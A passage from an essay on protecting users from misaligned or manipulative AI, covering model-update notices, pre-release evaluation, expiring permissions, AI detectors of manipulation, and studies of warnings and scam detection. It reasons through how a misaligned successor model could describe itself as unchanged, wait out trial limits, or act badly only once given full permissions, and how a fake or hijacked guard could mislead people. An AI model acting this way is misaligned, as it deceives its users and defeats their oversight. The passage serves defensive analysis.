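A company could tell its users before it replaces a model. Sending the notice costs almost nothing, and it gives the woman a reason to go back to reading her assistant's emails for a while or to lower its spending limit. The notice helps her less if she can't postpone the change. If the company updates the model every month, she will probably stop reading the notices. Criminals could also copy them, since "Your assistant has been updated" is a good opening for a message asking her to log in again.

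The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. This requirement does not include telling users about the change, and an assistant that handles email and household bills would probably not count as high-risk.

Evaluation before release can look for changes in behaviour. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) points out that an agent may behave differently with a new model even if that model performs well. It proposes running the agent with the old and new models and checking its decisions in three ways: the agent's account of itself, a separate model's opinion, and a mechanical comparison with answers known to be correct. The first check would be worth little against a misaligned successor, which could describe itself as unchanged. The third is harder to fool,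 but it covers only decisions whose right answer is already known.

Some of this research aims to make successions smoother, which may make them harder to notice. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) treats an agent as the same one after its model changes, provided its identity, memory and working code carry over, and raises the question of who may authorise the successor. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests how faithfully different models keep to an identity the operator has written down. It explicitly does not test authentication. A misaligned model could score well on such a test, giving the woman even less reason to suspect a change.

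Evaluation also delays updates. During a six-week delay, users go without the improvements, which may include security fixes. A developer that expects to lose customers in that time has a reason to shorten the tests.

Companies could also make permissions lapse when the model changes, so that someone has to grant them again to the new model. Project Navi, a company that responded to the NIST draft, proposes "capability leases" for agents that write software. A lease, unlike a standing permission, ends unless someone renews it. The company's design also separates the untrusted agent from a protected broker and from the privileged program that carries out the work, and it includes a request for a person's informed consent.

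Such leases would keep the woman's permissions from outlasting her trust, and would limit what a thief can do with an account that nobody has used for months. But she would have to handle many requests for approval. If her assistant has six permissions and the model changes four times a year, she gets 24 requests a year. If she approves each one by habit 95 per cent of the time, the new model gets all six permissions at once in about 74 per cent of cases. Her occasional refusals don't help much, because she has no information about the model's aims and is as likely to refuse a benign successor as a misaligned one.

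Restoring permissions gradually, without asking her each time, may work better. A new model could begin with a monthly spending limit of $100 instead of $2,000 and draft emails without sending them. A patient misaligned model would wait for the limits to rise, but the delay gives other people time to discover the fault. If the chance that someone exposes it is 2 per cent each day, the chance that this happens during a 30-day trial is about 45 per cent. That chance would be much lower if the model behaved badly only with full permissions, because nobody would have granted them during the trial.

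### Using AI to resist AI

Benign AI might also protect people by making them harder to deceive. An assistant can flag a fake site, offer a second opinion on another AI's advice, or teach its user how manipulation works. Unlike the defences above, this help would be useful even against an unfamiliar AI that uses its own name.

Davidson (2023), in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, proposes a way to prepare such help in advance. It has three main steps:

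1. Researchers train a *persuader* AI, in a secure environment, to convince people of statements that the researchers know to be true or false. It may manipulate people if that works.
2. An *analyser* AI studies the conversations and describes the manipulation techniques in terms that people can understand and check.
3. Researchers train simpler *detector* AIs to recognise those techniques.

The detectors could then warn users, help people judge debates between AI systems, and penalise other models for manipulation during training. Researchers would repeat the process with each new generation of AI and never release the persuaders. Davidson thinks the detectors would therefore already have seen most of the tricks that a released model might invent. He also wants the detectors to be limited systems, because these would be less able to conspire with the AI they monitor.

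The scheme depends on a difference between techniques that work equally well for true and false claims, such as flattery, and techniques that work much better for true ones, such as a valid proof. A detector might learn, for example, that a deceptive AI is three times as likely as an honest one to use a particular form of argument in a given context. If 1 per cent of AI advisers are deceptive, one such flag raises the chance that an adviser is deceptive to only about 3 per cent. Three independent flags would raise it to about 21 per cent, so a detector would have to collect evidence over a long conversation or accept many false alarms.

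Davidson lists several limits. The approach will not scale to superintelligent AI, because people might not understand its techniques. It would miss manipulation by omission, such as an AI that never says anything good about a group it wants to undermine. The research could also do harm if someone leaked a powerful technique before the defences were ready. In the comments, Roger Dearnaley presses this last point. He compares the project to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and doubts that anyone could teach the public to resist a technique without revealing it. Wei Dai asks how the method could work in philosophy, where nobody has a reliable list of true and false statements to train on.

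### What warnings achieve

Davidson's post describes a plan but reports no experiment. Later studies have tested parts of that plan, mostly against human scammers or AI systems that researchers had told to persuade people.

A short warning can greatly reduce how far a model shifts people's political views. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political questions with a model that tried to change their minds. Some first read a short warning, written by the researchers, that such models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present one side of an issue. People who got no warning moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 in the model's direction. The warning reduced this movement by about 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60 per cent).

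Two further results bear on a misaligned AI, which would not announce its aims. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would argue for. This protected them no better than the general warning did, although the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The warning also caused no significant fall in people's trust in AI generally, so people may be able to resist an AI's arguments without becoming hostile to all AI. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether warned people also resist *good* advice. They measured opinions straight after the conversation, and their paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

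The labels in the DISARM study had a larger effect, but they relied on the manipulative AI recording its own plans. Detecting manipulation from the conversation alone is harder. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 571 Korean phone scams in which callers posed as prosecutors. The best of these models classified 98 per cent of test conversations correctly. Three commercial models without this training wrongly flagged 24 per cent of the conversations on average. Half the conversations were honest, so these models flagged nearly half of the honest ones. A user who got that many false alarms would soon learn to ignore them.

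Kim and colleagues then played a simulated scam call to 98 people. One group had no help, one received a single AI warning when the caller asked for financial information, and one saw the AI's running predictions of what the caller would say next. At the final stage, average suspicion was 4.43 without help, 5.63 after the single warning and 5.73 with the predictions. The two kinds of help differed by only 0.1 points at that stage, though Kim and colleagues favour the running predictions. Participants knew from the start that the call might be fraudulent, and the experiment measured their suspicion but did not test whether they would have paid.

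Helping people judge a conversation for themselves may protect them better than an alarm. *Making Sense of Scams* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2026) analysed 47 real scam conversations in which the scammer built trust over a long time. Up to the first request for money, the two parties' wording and grammar stayed about equally similar, but their messages drifted apart in meaning over the last ten exchanges. When 30 people saw these measures while trying to tell scams from honest conversations, they caught 83 per cent of the scams, up from 67 per cent, and 81 per cent of their accusations were correct, up from 56 per cent. Highlighting suspicious keywords barely helped. However, the drift may arise because human scammers have a script to get through, and an AI that answered every message attentively might not show it.

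Such help may not reach the people who need it most. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) found that people who were already good at recognising scams rated AI-generated help more useful than others did.

### When the guard becomes the target

If people obey a security system, it is worth impersonating. Criminals have long distributed fake antivirus programs and phoned people claiming to be from their bank's fraud department. The page Plus 5.6 sent its victims to posed as a security check. Kim and colleagues note that scammers can also counter a genuine alert, for example by sending forged court documents to someone who has been warned that a prosecutor is fake.

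Impersonation could cancel the benefit of a trusted guard. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 scam attempts on a group of people produce ten successes, and a guard that people obey cuts these to four. Scammers then send messages in the guard's name, and people obey 40 per cent of them. Fifteen such messages produce six successes, which cancels the whole benefit. The more readily people obey the guard, the fewer fake messages scammers need to do this.

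People don't always defer to an AI. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an AI that helps security analysts sort suspicious emails. Analysts who used it were 77 per cent more accurate than those who did not, and they were not prone to accept its "malicious" verdicts without checking. But they were professionals whose job is to check emails, and Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the product.

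Designers can also limit what an impostor gains. If the woman knows her guard only ever tells her to stop, and never to pay, log in or run a command, a fake guard could make her abandon a payment but would find it much harder to make her send one. This rule would have exposed the Plus 5.6 page, which told people to run a command. But a fake guard could still stop her from following a genuine warning or buying medicine she needs, and a hijacked or misaligned guard could help a scammer by raising no alarm.

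The guard is also vulnerable to succession. If the same company runs the woman's assistant and her guard on the same model, one bad update corrupts both. Suppose each misses 10 per cent of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, a harmful request gets past both 1 per cent of the time. If half of each system's failures come from a shared fault, the figure rises to about 5 per cent. A guard from a different developer would probably share fewer faults, but the woman would have to give a second company access to her affairs.

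Teaching people avoids some of these problems. If a benign AI teaches the woman to recognise false urgency, there is no account or permission for another system to take over, and she can use what she has learned against any AI, including her own assistant. There is little evidence that such lessons last, because these experiments measured people's judgement during or straight after the help. A better test would be to give half of a group of volunteers a month of practice with a benign AI, take the AI away, and then see which half was more likely to give in to a manipulative AI.
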